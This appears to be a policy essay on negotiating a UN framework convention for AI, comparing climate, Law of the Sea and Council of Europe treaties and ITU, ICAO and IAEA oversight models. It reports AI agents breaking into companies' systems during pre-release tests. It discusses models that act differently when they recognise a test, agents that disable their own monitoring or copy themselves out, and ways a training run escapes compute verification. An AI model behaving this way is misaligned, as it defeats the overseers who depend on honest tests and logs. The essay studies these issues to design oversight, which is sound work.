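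Models have since become much better at this. In September 2026 OpenAI rated its Astra model "Critical" for cyber-security, the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the model received this rating because, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, largely confirmed this. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), it reported that both models had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was 168 dollars.

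The test made the attack easier than it would be in real life. Nobody was defending the network, the models' safeguards were off, and an error in the set-up gave the models extra access at the start. A customer who asked the public version to attack a company would also face the safeguards OpenAI added for release. The same abilities help defenders find and repair flaws first, and OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a brief period when defenders may have the advantage.

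How long that period lasts depends partly on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Users can often remove these models' safeguards. After the July disclosures, Semafor's *Anthropic says Claude AI model hacked three companies* described such models as nearly as capable as frontier products. The research group Epoch AI gave a more precise estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). That estimate implies that a downloadable model could match the cyber capabilities of September's Astra by about spring 2027, long before governments could negotiate and ratify a treaty.

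The argument for international rules is strongest for risks that cross borders. A developer in one country can publish a model that a criminal in a second country uses against a hospital in a third. The hospital's government has no authority over the developer and may never find the criminal. The problem would be worse with a biological weapon, because an infection spreads regardless of where the attacker lives.

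The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the weapons themselves, and a 2004 Security Council resolution obliges all states to keep them out of terrorists' hands, but neither contains rules for AI models. An AI convention could fill this gap with common tests before a developer publishes a powerful model. It would still depend on the countries where the developers are based, and the best open-weight models in late 2026 came from China.

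Balakrishnan spoke of "rogue actors", which usually means terrorists and criminals, but the espionage case had links to a state. A government may promise to keep AI from terrorists and still use it to spy, so a treaty on misuse would probably have to exclude state espionage to win broad support.

### Persuasion and public trust

Balakrishnan's third risk covers so much that no single study can test it. The political part has the best experiments.

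In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), a study by the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donation result is more impressive because many persuasion studies only ask people whether they have changed their minds, and changing an answer is easier than giving money away.

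Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested something closer to secret manipulation in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026). Their experiment had 3,160 participants and used a chatbot that covertly argued against people's views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, those people's opinions had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved opinion by 21 points.

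The two studies are fairly consistent. AI is very good at persuading people who choose to discuss a subject with it, but few people discuss economic policy with a chatbot. A hidden campaign can influence users only when the subject comes up, and it has to stay subtle. A one-point effect is small, but it would not be negligible if a company or government could apply it to tens of millions of users before a close election. The study covered only one policy, and people may hold their views on a candidate more or less firmly than their views on that policy.

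Neither experiment tests whether fake images and videos damage trust, the harm Balakrishnan described at the Asia Society. A voter might recognize every fake and still stop believing genuine recordings, and a study that measures changes in opinion on a policy would not detect that.

Political persuasion crosses borders when a foreign government runs the campaign, and governments ran such campaigns long before AI. National law can handle much of this risk. A country can ban deepfakes at election time, as Singapore has, and set conditions for any chatbot or social network that does business there. These rules are harder to enforce against an anonymous operator abroad. An agreement on standard labels for AI-generated content would help, but governments that run such campaigns have little reason to follow it.

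### Jobs

The best figures on AI's effect on employment come from the United States, and they differ on how large it is. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off more than 1.5 million people in an ordinary month. The bank also estimates that construction work tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above its earlier trend. These jobs do not cancel out the layoffs, because a laid-off graphic designer will not usually become an electrician.

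Counts of layoffs blamed on AI may include cuts that companies would have made anyway, since AI sounds better than weak sales as a reason. More importantly, the counts probably miss most of the effect, because a company that no longer needs junior staff can stop hiring them without laying anyone off. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US looked for these missing jobs and found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to Axios' *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

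The researchers name AI as a possible cause, and it is hard to be more certain than that. The decline began only five months after ChatGPT came out, when AI could do far less office work than it can now. Interest rates had also risen sharply, and technology companies were reversing their pandemic hiring boom. Some of the 1.5 million would be missing even without AI. But those other causes should fade with time, so if the gap kept growing, AI would become a more likely explanation.

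Overall US unemployment was only 4.0% in November 2026, although payrolls fell by 6,000 that month (HRD America, *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*, December 2026). So far this looks more like a harder start for young office workers than mass unemployment. Balakrishnan fears future economic disruption, and these figures neither confirm that fear nor do much to ease it, because companies usually take years to reorganise their work around a new technology.

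Jobs are the weakest part of the case for a treaty. A government can retrain workers, change its taxes or pay benefits without other countries' agreement. The cross-border problem is mostly about money. If an American model replaces a call centre in Manila, the Philippines loses wages and tax revenue while the profit goes to California, and no Philippine law can fully reverse that. Governments could deal with this through tax agreements, trade rules or a fund for poorer countries.

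## How a framework convention is negotiated and what it can bind states to

If governments opened talks on an AI convention in December 2027 and worked as fast as they did on climate change, the treaty would bind its first members in March 2031. It would probably require little of them at first, because vague duties are quicker to agree on than precise ones. The United States and China could decline to join whether the duties were vague or precise.

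### From a mandate to a treaty in force

Treaty talks at the UN usually begin with a General Assembly resolution that sets up a negotiating body and gives it a mandate. Malta, a small state, started the process for climate change by bringing the subject to the Assembly in 1988, and on 21 December 1990 the Assembly created a committee to draft a framework convention, according to the UN Audiovisual Library of International Law's *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*. After Balakrishnan's speech, Singapore's proposal is at best at the stage Malta's had reached in 1988, two years before the committee received its mandate.

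No state can veto a General Assembly mandate to negotiate a treaty. In December 2019 the Assembly voted 79 to 60 to open talks on a cybercrime treaty, with the United States and the EU's members voting against. They took part in the talks anyway because they did not want the text written without them. Opponents have more power over the budget, which needs a two-thirds majority. The United States and China together owe about 42% of the UN's regular budget, and a government that pays late can hamper the work of any new committee.

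Governments also argue about where to hold the talks. According to a UN history page, also titled *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*, developing countries rejected a plan to negotiate on climate under the UN's weather and environment agencies. They felt that the scientific process had neglected their concerns, so the talks went to the General Assembly. Poorer countries may well prefer the General Assembly for an AI treaty too, if the alternative is a technical agency or a group of countries with frontier AI companies.

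The climate committee was open to every UN member and held five sessions between February 1991 and May 1992, in Washington, Geneva, Nairobi and New York. According to IISD, a Canadian institute that reports on environmental negotiations, delegates from more than 150 states disagreed about binding emissions targets, money and technology transfer, and tried to reach consensus.

Consensus means that nobody formally objects. It is easier to reach than unanimity, since a government that dislikes a clause can keep quiet. But it gives a stubborn minority a lot of power, because the chair will usually soften a clause rather than lose an important country. In the negotiations for the 1992 UN climate convention, the United States refused binding emissions targets. The final text had none, and the United States ratified it that October.

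Most UN negotiating bodies can vote if consensus fails. When the talks on the UN cybercrime convention ended in August 2024, Iran forced votes on deleting several human rights clauses and lost. A single country can therefore delay a text, but can block it only if the others are unwilling to outvote it. They would be far less willing to outvote the United States or China on AI than they were to outvote Iran.

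Adopting a treaty fixes its wording but does not bind any state. The climate committee adopted its text on 9 May 1992, less than a month before a summit in Rio de Janeiro. The UN General Assembly had made that summit the deadline, and repeated this in *Protection of global climate for present and future generations of mankind* (1991). By the end of the summit, 154 states had signed.

After states sign a treaty, their national parliaments can still block it. The ratifications required for it to take effect can also give individual states a veto. The climate convention needed 50 and entered into force on 21 March 1994. The Kyoto Protocol needed 55, including richer countries that had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States pulled out in 2001, the protocol could not take effect without Russia, which did not ratify it until late 2004. The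 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests needs ratification by 44 named states, including the United States and China, and is still not in force thirty years later. An AI convention that required ratification by every country with a frontier developer could easily be delayed in the same way.

### Meetings of the parties and protocols

A framework convention sets up a conference of the parties, a regular meeting of the states that have joined. The parties to the climate convention first met in Berlin in the spring of 1995. Between the convention's adoption and that meeting, the negotiating committee held six more sessions to prepare for it.

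The parties to the UN climate convention have never agreed on voting rules, so they still decide by consensus. In Copenhagen in 2009, a handful of countries prevented the conference from adopting an accord that the United States, China and other large economies had worked out. A voting rule in the text of an AI convention could prevent this. The 2023 high seas agreement lets its parties decide most matters by a two-thirds majority once they have exhausted attempts at consensus.

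States then negotiate, adopt and ratify each protocol separately. They adopted the Kyoto Protocol in December 1997, and it took effect in February 2005. They adopted the Paris Agreement, a later treaty under the same convention, in December 2015, and it took effect in November 2016. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024), the most detailed study of a framework convention for AI, explains that normally only members of the parent treaty may join a protocol.

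### The same timetable applied to AI

December 2027 is a plausible date for a mandate to negotiate, because governments will be reviewing the Global Digital Compact in the Assembly session that opens that September. If each later step took as long as it did for the climate convention and its first protocol, states would adopt an AI convention in May 2029 and it would enter into force in March 2031. They would adopt the first protocol in December 2034, and it would take effect in February 2042.

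These dates are an illustration, not a forecast, because other treaties have moved at very different speeds. The climate negotiators had a summit as their deadline and two years of preparation before they began, and the end of the Cold War helped them.

| Treaty | Mandate or start of talks | Text adopted | In force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Climate convention | December 1990 | May 1992 | March 1994 |
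| Kyoto Protocol | April 1995 | December 1997 | February 2005 |
| Paris Agreement | December 2011 | December 2015 | November 2016 |
| Law of the Sea convention | December 1973 | April 1982 | November 1994 |
| High seas agreement | December 2017 | June 2023 | January 2026 |
| Council of Europe AI convention | June 2022 | May 2024 | not by late October 2026 |

An AI convention would take effect in January 2036 if it moved at the pace of the high seas agreement, or in late 2048 at the pace of the Law of the Sea convention. The time between adoption and entry into force varies as much as the length of the negotiations, from eleven months for the Paris Agreement to more than twelve years for the Law of the Sea convention. A government that wants an AI treaty soon should therefore think about ratification while it is still drafting.

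### The Law of the Sea and Singapore's part in it

The Law of the Sea convention is nearly the opposite of a framework convention. Its drafters tried to settle nearly everything at once, from the width of coastal waters to mining on the deep seabed, in 320 articles and nine annexes. They treated the text as a package, so a country could not accept the parts it liked and refuse the rest. This let countries trade concessions. Coastal states got control of resources up to 200 nautical miles from shore, and naval and trading powers got the right to pass through straits. But it also meant that an important country could stay out of the whole treaty because it objected to one part.

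Tommy Koh, a Singaporean diplomat and law professor, presided over the last two years of talks on the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Singapore depends on shipping and lies on one of the world's busiest straits, so the rules on passage mattered a great deal to it. On 30 April 1982, the conference held a vote at the United States' request and adopted the text by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States and Türkiye, whose president now wants a common legal framework for AI, were two of the four states that voted against it.

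President Ronald Reagan refused to sign the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea mainly because of its chapter on seabed mining, which would have made companies share their technology with an international mining enterprise and, through it, with poorer countries. Governments rewrote that chapter in 1994 to meet American objections, and most other industrial countries then joined. The US Senate has never voted on the convention, but the United States follows most of the rules outside the seabed mining chapter, which it regards as binding custom.

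An AI convention could run into a similar problem. Many governments want access to AI in return for supporting safeguards. The United States would probably reject a duty to share models or chips, and the seabed chapter shows that removing such a clause later may not bring it back. A fund for training and computing time, paid for by voluntary contributions, would be easier for the United States to accept but would offer poorer countries less.

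The high seas agreement was added later to the Law of the Sea, so even that detailed code needed follow-up treaties. Rena Lee led the high seas talks from 2018 to 2023. Like Koh, she chaired a negotiation that her government had not started. Other delegations trust a chair partly because she has no text of her own to promote, so if Singapore becomes the main sponsor of an AI convention, it may have to let another country chair the talks.

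### What the Council of Europe's convention requires

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, adopted a framework convention on AI in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. It is the first binding international treaty on AI.

The AI convention published by the Council of Europe (2024) has 36 articles, which bind members more tightly on some points than on others. Each member "shall adopt or maintain measures" on privacy, equality, transparency and accountability, but only has to "seek to ensure" that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. Members are "called upon" to set up supervised environments for testing. They must identify and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and require testing before first use "where appropriate". They must also consider whether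 to ban some uses, set up an independent domestic body to oversee compliance, and report to the other members within two years of joining.

The drafters had in mind cases like a ministry using an AI system to decide on disability benefits. The government would have to document how the system works, give applicants enough information to contest a decision, and give them somewhere to complain.

The exemptions are wide:

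- *National security and defence.* Members need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, provided these respect international law. National defence is entirely outside its scope.
- *Research and development.* The convention does not cover systems that are not yet available for use, unless the way they are tested could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
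- *Private companies.* Members must address the risks from companies, but may choose between applying the convention's principles to them and taking "other appropriate measures".

*Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) reconstructs the negotiations from interviews with participants. The United States said from the start that it could not accept binding rules for private companies, and Canada, Japan and Britain supported it. The European Commission wanted companies covered by default but gave way to keep the United States in. US officials wanted the convention to cover national security, partly so that China could not easily join without accepting limits on its security services, but the Commission had no mandate from EU governments to include it. On both issues, negotiators accepted less precise duties to keep membership broad.

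The Council of Europe's framework convention on artificial intelligence needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from the organisation's member states. On 23 October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but only the EU had ratified it, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in the Dutch government's Treaty Database. The EU is not a member state. It ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), after the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Hoxtell considers it highly unlikely that the United States will ratify under Trump.

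The Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin, where Hoxtell works, called the treaty "a solid foundation" in a policy brief that also acknowledged the treaty's flaws (GPPi, 2026). *The Drawbacks of International Law in Governing Artificial Intelligence*, an article from SCL, a British society for technology law, argues that the treaty does not address the substance of AI's risks. For Balakrishnan's purposes, the second view is more accurate. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined rules for general-purpose AI, which includes frontier models. Eight of the twenty jurisdictions had negotiated or signed the treaty, but none had gained a duty aimed at such models as a result.

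### What a UN treaty would add

The most obvious gain from a UN treaty would be wider membership. China and India took no part in the Council of Europe's talks. Five Latin American countries took part, but by July 2025 no country from the "Global Majority", roughly the developing world, had signed the resulting convention, according to *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026). Uruguay became the first that September. A country that did not take part in the talks, such as Singapore, can join only after the convention enters into force, and only if every existing member agrees to invite it, so Hoxtell's description of the convention as open to any state is only partly right. A UN treaty would normally be open to all states from the first day.

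A UN treaty could also cover different risks. The Council of Europe's members focus on AI's effects on human rights and democracy. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon threatens the right to life, but that right leads only indirectly to a duty to test models for biological knowledge. A UN convention could impose that duty directly. It could also cover what companies do before they release a model. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other organisations' systems during pre-release tests, and it is unclear whether the European exemption for research covers those tests. The break-ins exposed private data, which is a human rights concern, but a government that wanted to protect its companies could argue that the tests themselves posed no danger to human rights.

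Like other treaties of this kind, a UN convention would bind states, not companies. It could, for example, oblige the United States to make OpenAI test its models. A general duty in the convention might read: "Each party shall ensure that developers on its territory test frontier models before release and can stop them." A protocol would then say which models count, who tests them and how quickly the developer must be able to stop one. A state that broke its promise would face complaints from other members and perhaps a dispute procedure, but no police force could make it comply.

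Military uses would be much harder to include, because neither the United States nor China is likely to accept foreign rules for its armed forces. But a defence exemption like the European one would exclude Balakrishnan's request for human control of nuclear weapons. Singapore would then have to pursue that request elsewhere, such as in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee.

A UN text that only repeated general principles would add signatures to the Council of Europe's convention and little else.

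### The scholarly case for and against the form

Villalobos and Maas compare the framework form with the "piecemeal" approach, in which states write a separate treaty for each problem.

Supporters of a framework convention think it could prevent a split into rival treaties. Without one, the United States and its allies might agree on a treaty about model safety that does not limit their lead, while China gathers developing countries around a treaty about sharing the benefits. A single convention could contain a vague promise on each subject and leave the hard bargaining for later. States that join also have a right to take part in that later bargaining, which matters a lot to a small state.

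The other main argument for a two-stage treaty is that it lets governments begin with general duties and add details as they learn. Governments know least about a technology when it is easiest to regulate, and by the time they understand it, people and companies depend on it. Detailed articles are hard to change once a treaty is in force. Amending the Council of Europe's convention, for example, requires every member's acceptance.

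Drafters could easily get a detail such as a computing threshold wrong. Many proposals would regulate any model whose training used more than a set number of calculations. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found proposed thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ calculations, a ten-thousand-fold range. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power needed for a given ability, so even a sensible threshold would go out of date. One draft treaty in the review would have the parties meet at least once a year to revise it. It would make little sense to put such a number in an article that 150 parliaments have to ratify.

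Critics reply that delay is the main problem. Matz-Lück (2009), in *Framework Conventions as a Regulatory Tool*, argues that states choose a framework when they are already struggling to agree, so they should expect the protocols to be hard to negotiate too. Villalobos and Maas accept much of this. They warn that some governments will treat a minimum duty as the most they need to do, and that general obligations may be too little for risks that could arrive sooner than those of climate change. Other researchers in Scholefield and colleagues' review would rather begin with voluntary standards and cooperation between existing bodies than with a treaty, because these can start at once and might lead to a treaty later. Singapore has taken this approach to testing and standards.

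Villalobos and Maas propose a hybrid in which states would write precise duties where they already agree and leave the rest to protocols. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste does this, with detailed rules on shipping waste and a later protocol on who pays for damage. The convention they propose would also list the protocols, set deadlines for negotiating them, and offer members economic advantages such as easier access to markets. Cass-Beggs and colleagues make a similar proposal in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (2024), with nine possible protocols.

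The hybrid seems clearly better than a bare framework. The tobacco convention of 2003, which *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites among its precedents, is a framework convention that also sets a specific duty. Within three years, its members must put health warnings on at least 30% of the main sides of a cigarette packet, which anyone can check by measuring. The convention took effect in under two years and has more than 180 members, including China but not the United States. An equivalent for AI might be a duty to report a serious incident to other governments within three days. Deadlines for protocols are less convincing, because states that a treaty requires to negotiate may still fail to agree. The parties to the climate convention set a 2009 deadline for a new agreement and reached one in 2015.

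### Slowness, weak duties and absent powers

The record mostly supports the complaint that treaties are slow. The Kyoto Protocol took effect eleven years after the climate convention did, and the two main protocols to the biodiversity convention took effect ten and twenty-one years after that convention. Isabella Wilkinson of Chatham House, a London research institute, doubted that the UN's decision-making could keep up with AI even in its new advisory bodies, according to National Herald's *UN moves to regulate AI amid warnings of disinformation, bio‑threats*. The Scientific Panel cited a study in which the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubled every four to seven months. If that rate continued, the length would double between five and ten times from a mandate in December 2027 to entry into force in March 2031.

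Some treaties have taken effect faster. A treaty obliging states to warn each other of nuclear accidents was in force by the end of October 1986, after the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April. It was short and dealt with one problem, and governments had just seen why it was needed. The ozone treaties were fairly quick too. States agreed on a framework, the Vienna Convention, in 1985 and on the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and the two entered into force four months apart, as Villalobos and Maas note.

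A narrow treaty on incident warnings could be in force years before a broad convention, and governments could negotiate both. The broad convention would come too late for the AI models of 2027, but it would set up meetings, decision rules and a budget for dealing with later models.

The climate and ozone treaties also had very different results, although both began as framework conventions with vague duties. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are more than 60% higher than in 1990, after three decades of climate conferences. Under the Montreal Protocol, countries have phased out about 99% of the ozone-destroying chemicals it controls. The framework form alone cannot explain this difference. The Montreal Protocol added provisions to the ozone framework, all of which an AI protocol could copy. It set dates and quantities, and its members restricted trade in the chemicals with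 countries that stayed out. A two-thirds majority of members can also tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, and the change binds all members without a new round of ratification.

The economics of the Montreal Protocol would be harder to reproduce in an AI protocol. A few chemical companies made most of the ozone-depleting substances and could sell substitutes instead. Frontier AI also comes from a few companies, so it is easier to regulate than carbon dioxide, which comes from cars and power stations everywhere. But those companies have no safer product that would earn them as much money. AI is probably somewhere between ozone-depleting substances and carbon dioxide in how hard it is to regulate, and an AI protocol with real limits would meet more resistance than Montreal did.

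The absence of great powers is the most serious of the three problems for AI. The Law of the Sea convention works reasonably well without the United States because the American navy benefits from its rules on passage. The United States may not benefit in the same way from a rule that makes American companies wait before releasing a model. A closer comparison is the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons outright. It went from mandate to adoption in less than a year, and 122 states voted for it, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined or given up a warhead because of it. Singapore, the only state to abstain, presumably understands the limits of a treaty without the countries that own the technology.

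A state can join a framework convention without giving up much and accept stricter duties later, which is an advantage over a ban. China could plausibly join on those terms. The high seas agreement is a possible model for including the United States. It is open to countries outside the Law of the Sea convention, and the United States signed it in 2023 but has not ratified it. The drafters of an AI convention could open a protocol on testing and incident warnings to states that reject the parent treaty. Poorer countries might object, because the United States could then join the protocol without taking on the convention's promises to share the benefits of AI.

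## What an international AI institution would have to do

A treaty that requires tests and accident reports needs an institution to write the tests, read the reports and check that states comply. Balakrishnan offered two models for it, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the IAEA. He and Teo also pointed to civil aviation, where the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets the rules. An AI institution could use existing methods to do much of what the ITU and ICAO do. Nuclear-style inspection would be harder. Inspectors could start counting the chips in large data centres fairly soon, but they have no proven way to find out what a rival power is running on them.

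### The ITU: frequencies and standards

Radio waves cross borders, so neighbouring countries that use the same frequency can interfere with each other's signals. Governments prevent this with the Radio Regulations, which the ITU describes as a binding treaty on who may use which frequency bands and for what. National regulators license individual transmitters. Governments meet to revise the treaty only every three to four years, and they set the general scope of each conference four to six years ahead, according to the ITU.

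The ITU's technical standards are voluntary. According to the ITU, more than 6,000 are in force, on subjects such as broadband and network security, and each becomes binding in a country only when that country writes it into law. Companies mostly follow them anyway, which the ITU attributes to the quality of the standards and the need for networks to connect with one another.

The ITU can do most of this without inspectors, because when a country ignores the rules, its own broadcasts usually suffer or its phones stop working abroad. ITU members take almost all decisions by consensus, and a state can enter a reservation against part of a treaty it does not want to apply, according to the ITU's *What's the difference between types of texts?*. The system is weak against a government that wants to cause interference. In 2024 the ITU's Radio Regulations Board asked Russia to stop disrupting several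 European countries' satellites, but it could not make Russia comply.

### ICAO: standards, audits and accidents

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) can change its rules without national parliaments approving each change. Its council, which the member states elect, adopts a standard by a two-thirds vote, and the standard takes effect unless a majority of all members object. An AI convention could use the same procedure for details that go out of date quickly, such as computing thresholds.

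ICAO also audits governments. Its auditors check whether a country has proper aviation laws, enough trained inspectors and an independent way to investigate accidents, and ICAO publishes the scores. In 2015 it announced a serious safety concern about how Thailand licensed its airlines. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and the United States lowered Thailand's safety rating. Thailand re-examined its airlines, and ICAO withdrew the warning in 2017. ICAO had not fined anyone, but its finding mattered because other countries control their own airspace and acted on it.

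After an aircraft crashes, the country where it happened leads the investigation, and the countries that designed, built, registered and operated the aircraft may take part. Under ICAO's rules, investigators work only to prevent future accidents and do not assign blame. In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed after software kept pushing their noses down because of a faulty reading from one sensor. Singapore closed its airspace to the model on 12 March 2019, a day before the American regulator grounded it. Singapore had no say in the aircraft's design but could keep it out of its airspace. It would presumably like the same power to keep out AI models.

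### The IAEA: counting nuclear material

The IAEA starts from a state's declaration of how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors audit a plant's books, compare them with the declaration and check the material itself, according to the IAEA. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved it. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports nearly 3,000 field verifications in 2025, nearly 1,400 cameras and more than 24,000 seals that inspectors checked.

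The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) bases its timetable for detecting missing nuclear material on how fast a state could turn the material into a bomb. Slides from an IAEA training course give a goal of one month for material ready for weapons use, such as highly enriched uranium. The goal is three months if such material is still in spent fuel, and a year if the material first needs more enrichment or time in a reactor. The agency also uses a threshold of about 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, above which it cannot rule out that a state could build a bomb.

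Accurate records of nuclear material are little help if a state also has secret plants, as Iraq did before the 1991 Gulf War. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency relied partly on intelligence services and whistleblowers to detect hidden nuclear work in Iraq and Iran. The Additional Protocol, an optional agreement for states, gives the agency's inspectors access to more places, usually with 24 hours' notice and sometimes with two.

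The IAEA's power comes from law and trade. According to the IAEA, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force in June 2025. A state without one finds it hard to buy reactors or fuel. If a state breaks its agreement, the agency's board can report it to the Security Council, where a permanent member can veto any response.

After Israel attacked it in June 2025, Iran kept inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) out of its enrichment sites. The agency could raise the alarm within weeks, but it had no means of getting back in by itself. On 30 July it reminded Iran that a monthly check on its highly enriched uranium was overdue (IAEA, 2025). In February 2026 it stopped all field verification in Iran, its director general told the board (IAEA, 2026). By June it could draw no conclusion about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, the UK, France, Germany and the United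 States said in a joint statement (UK government, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2026). That month the agency's head said that inspections would resume under an interim deal between Washington and Tehran, a day after Iran had denied that inspectors would examine the bombed sites (Yamaguchi and Gambrell, *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's nuclear sites*, 2026).

### Tests, limits and incident reports for AI

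Experts from companies and governments could agree on test methods through an AI institution, much as they agree on telecommunications standards through the ITU. Singapore's proposed standard for testing text-based models would give them a draft to start from. But a model still works if its developer skips a safety test, whereas a phone that doesn't meet the ITU's standards can't make calls. The institution would therefore need countries to refuse models that lack a certificate, much as they close their airspace to aircraft that don't meet safety standards.

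AI models, unlike aircraft, might behave better during a regulator's tests, since the Scientific Panel found that they increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars are a closer precedent. Their software detected emissions tests and cleaned up the exhaust only while the tests lasted, and American researchers noticed the difference by measuring emissions on the road. An AI institution would also have to examine how models behave in ordinary use. Its job would be harder, because Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose and could explain it, while an AI developer may not know that its model behaves differently in tests.

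**Limits on autonomous systems.** The Radio Regulations already limit machines by restricting which frequency bands transmitters may use. A comparable rule for AI agents might forbid them to switch off their own monitoring or start copies of themselves on outside computers. Anyone with the right antenna can detect and locate a transmitter that breaks the rules, but the evidence that an agent has broken them is mostly in its own company's logs. Limits on agents would therefore mean little unless companies had to keep those logs and show them to an evaluator. A rule requiring human control of nuclear weapons would be even harder to check, because no nuclear power will let foreigners examine its launch systems.

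Incident learning is the part of aviation that AI could copy soonest. It has already worked once without an institution, when OpenAI's July disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. An institution could make such reports routine, with a standard format, a deadline and some protection for companies that come forward.

The main difference is that the victims of an AI break-in may notice nothing, as Anthropic found, whereas an airliner crash is obvious. An AI institution that waited for complaints would miss many break-ins, so it would have to require companies to search their logs, as airlines routinely do with flight data. Aviation investigators can also study the same type of aircraft for decades, whereas a company may replace an AI model before investigators finish their report, so lessons about containment would last longer than lessons about a particular model.

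**Verification.** Nuclear safeguards work because a bomb needs a rare material that is hard to make. If someone steals a kilogram of it, the amount left no longer matches the records. A trained AI model is a file, so a thief can copy it, leave the original in place, and have the copy in another country within hours. Physics also determines how much uranium a bomb needs, so the IAEA can use the same figures for decades, whereas a computing threshold goes out of date as algorithms improve.

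Chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how few companies can make the best ones. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all advanced processors, three firms supply the fast memory, and only ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines that print the finest circuits. An institution with access to those companies could record each new chip as it left the factory. Chips already in use would be harder to record.

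### An illustration: counting the chips in one training run

As a hypothetical example, suppose a protocol requires states to report any training run of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. That is ten times the threshold at which the EU presumes a model to have "high impact capabilities". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) criticises the EU threshold for staying fixed while training runs grow. Suppose also that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

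- 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds of work for one chip
- 2.5 × 10¹¹ ÷ 86,400 seconds in a day ≈ 2.9 million chip-days
- 2.9 million chip-days ÷ 100 days ≈ 29,000 chips

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 Nvidia H100-class chips draw about 10 megawatts. At that rate, this run would draw about 29 megawatts, roughly as much as 24,000 American homes.

A satellite would probably spot a data centre of that size, since even one a third as large needs cooling equipment normally found on much larger buildings. In one study that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, software that searched satellite images identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

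An inspector on site could compare the serial numbers of 29,000 chips with the manufacturer's sales records and read the electricity meter. Over 100 days the chips would use about 70 million kilowatt-hours. If the company had declared only a 30-day job, it would have to explain the other 49 million. The inspector could not tell from the meter whether the chips were training a model, answering customers' questions or forecasting the weather.

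The same run becomes much harder to find with small changes:

| What changes | Chips and power | What an outsider might notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 29,000 chips on one site, 29 MW | Large cooling plant, visible by satellite |
| Better algorithms need a third of the operations | 9,600 chips, just under 10 MW | At the edge of what satellites can find |
| The run takes 300 days instead of 100 | 9,600 chips, just under 10 MW | The same |
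| The developer spreads the run over 29 sites | 1,000 chips and 1 MW at each | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel |
| The developer works with an existing model | Whatever chips it already has | Nothing new |

With better algorithms, the training run would fall below the reporting threshold, so the developer could train an equally capable model without breaking any rule. Splitting the run across several sites would break the rule but hide the evidence. Training this way is slower and wastes some computing power because the sites have to exchange results over ordinary networks, but methods that need less bandwidth are reducing the delay and waste.

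Heavy use of existing models may be the biggest gap. A company can get more out of a finished model by letting it work longer on each problem or by running thousands of copies together. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July did so during a test, so a treaty that covered only large training runs would not have applied to them. A developer can also train a finished model further with little computing power. One draft agreement in Koopmanschap and Barten's review would prohibit such extra training above 10²³ operations. On the assumptions used here, 29 chips could perform that many operations in 100 days, and they would fit into four ordinary AI servers, which no satellite would find.

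An inspector also has to account for undeclared chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but located the data centres of only 15%. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would trace many of the rest and leave on the order of a million unaccounted for, enough for more than 30 runs of this size at once. They conclude that it would be difficult to hide 100,000 chips in one place, but that nobody can rule it out.

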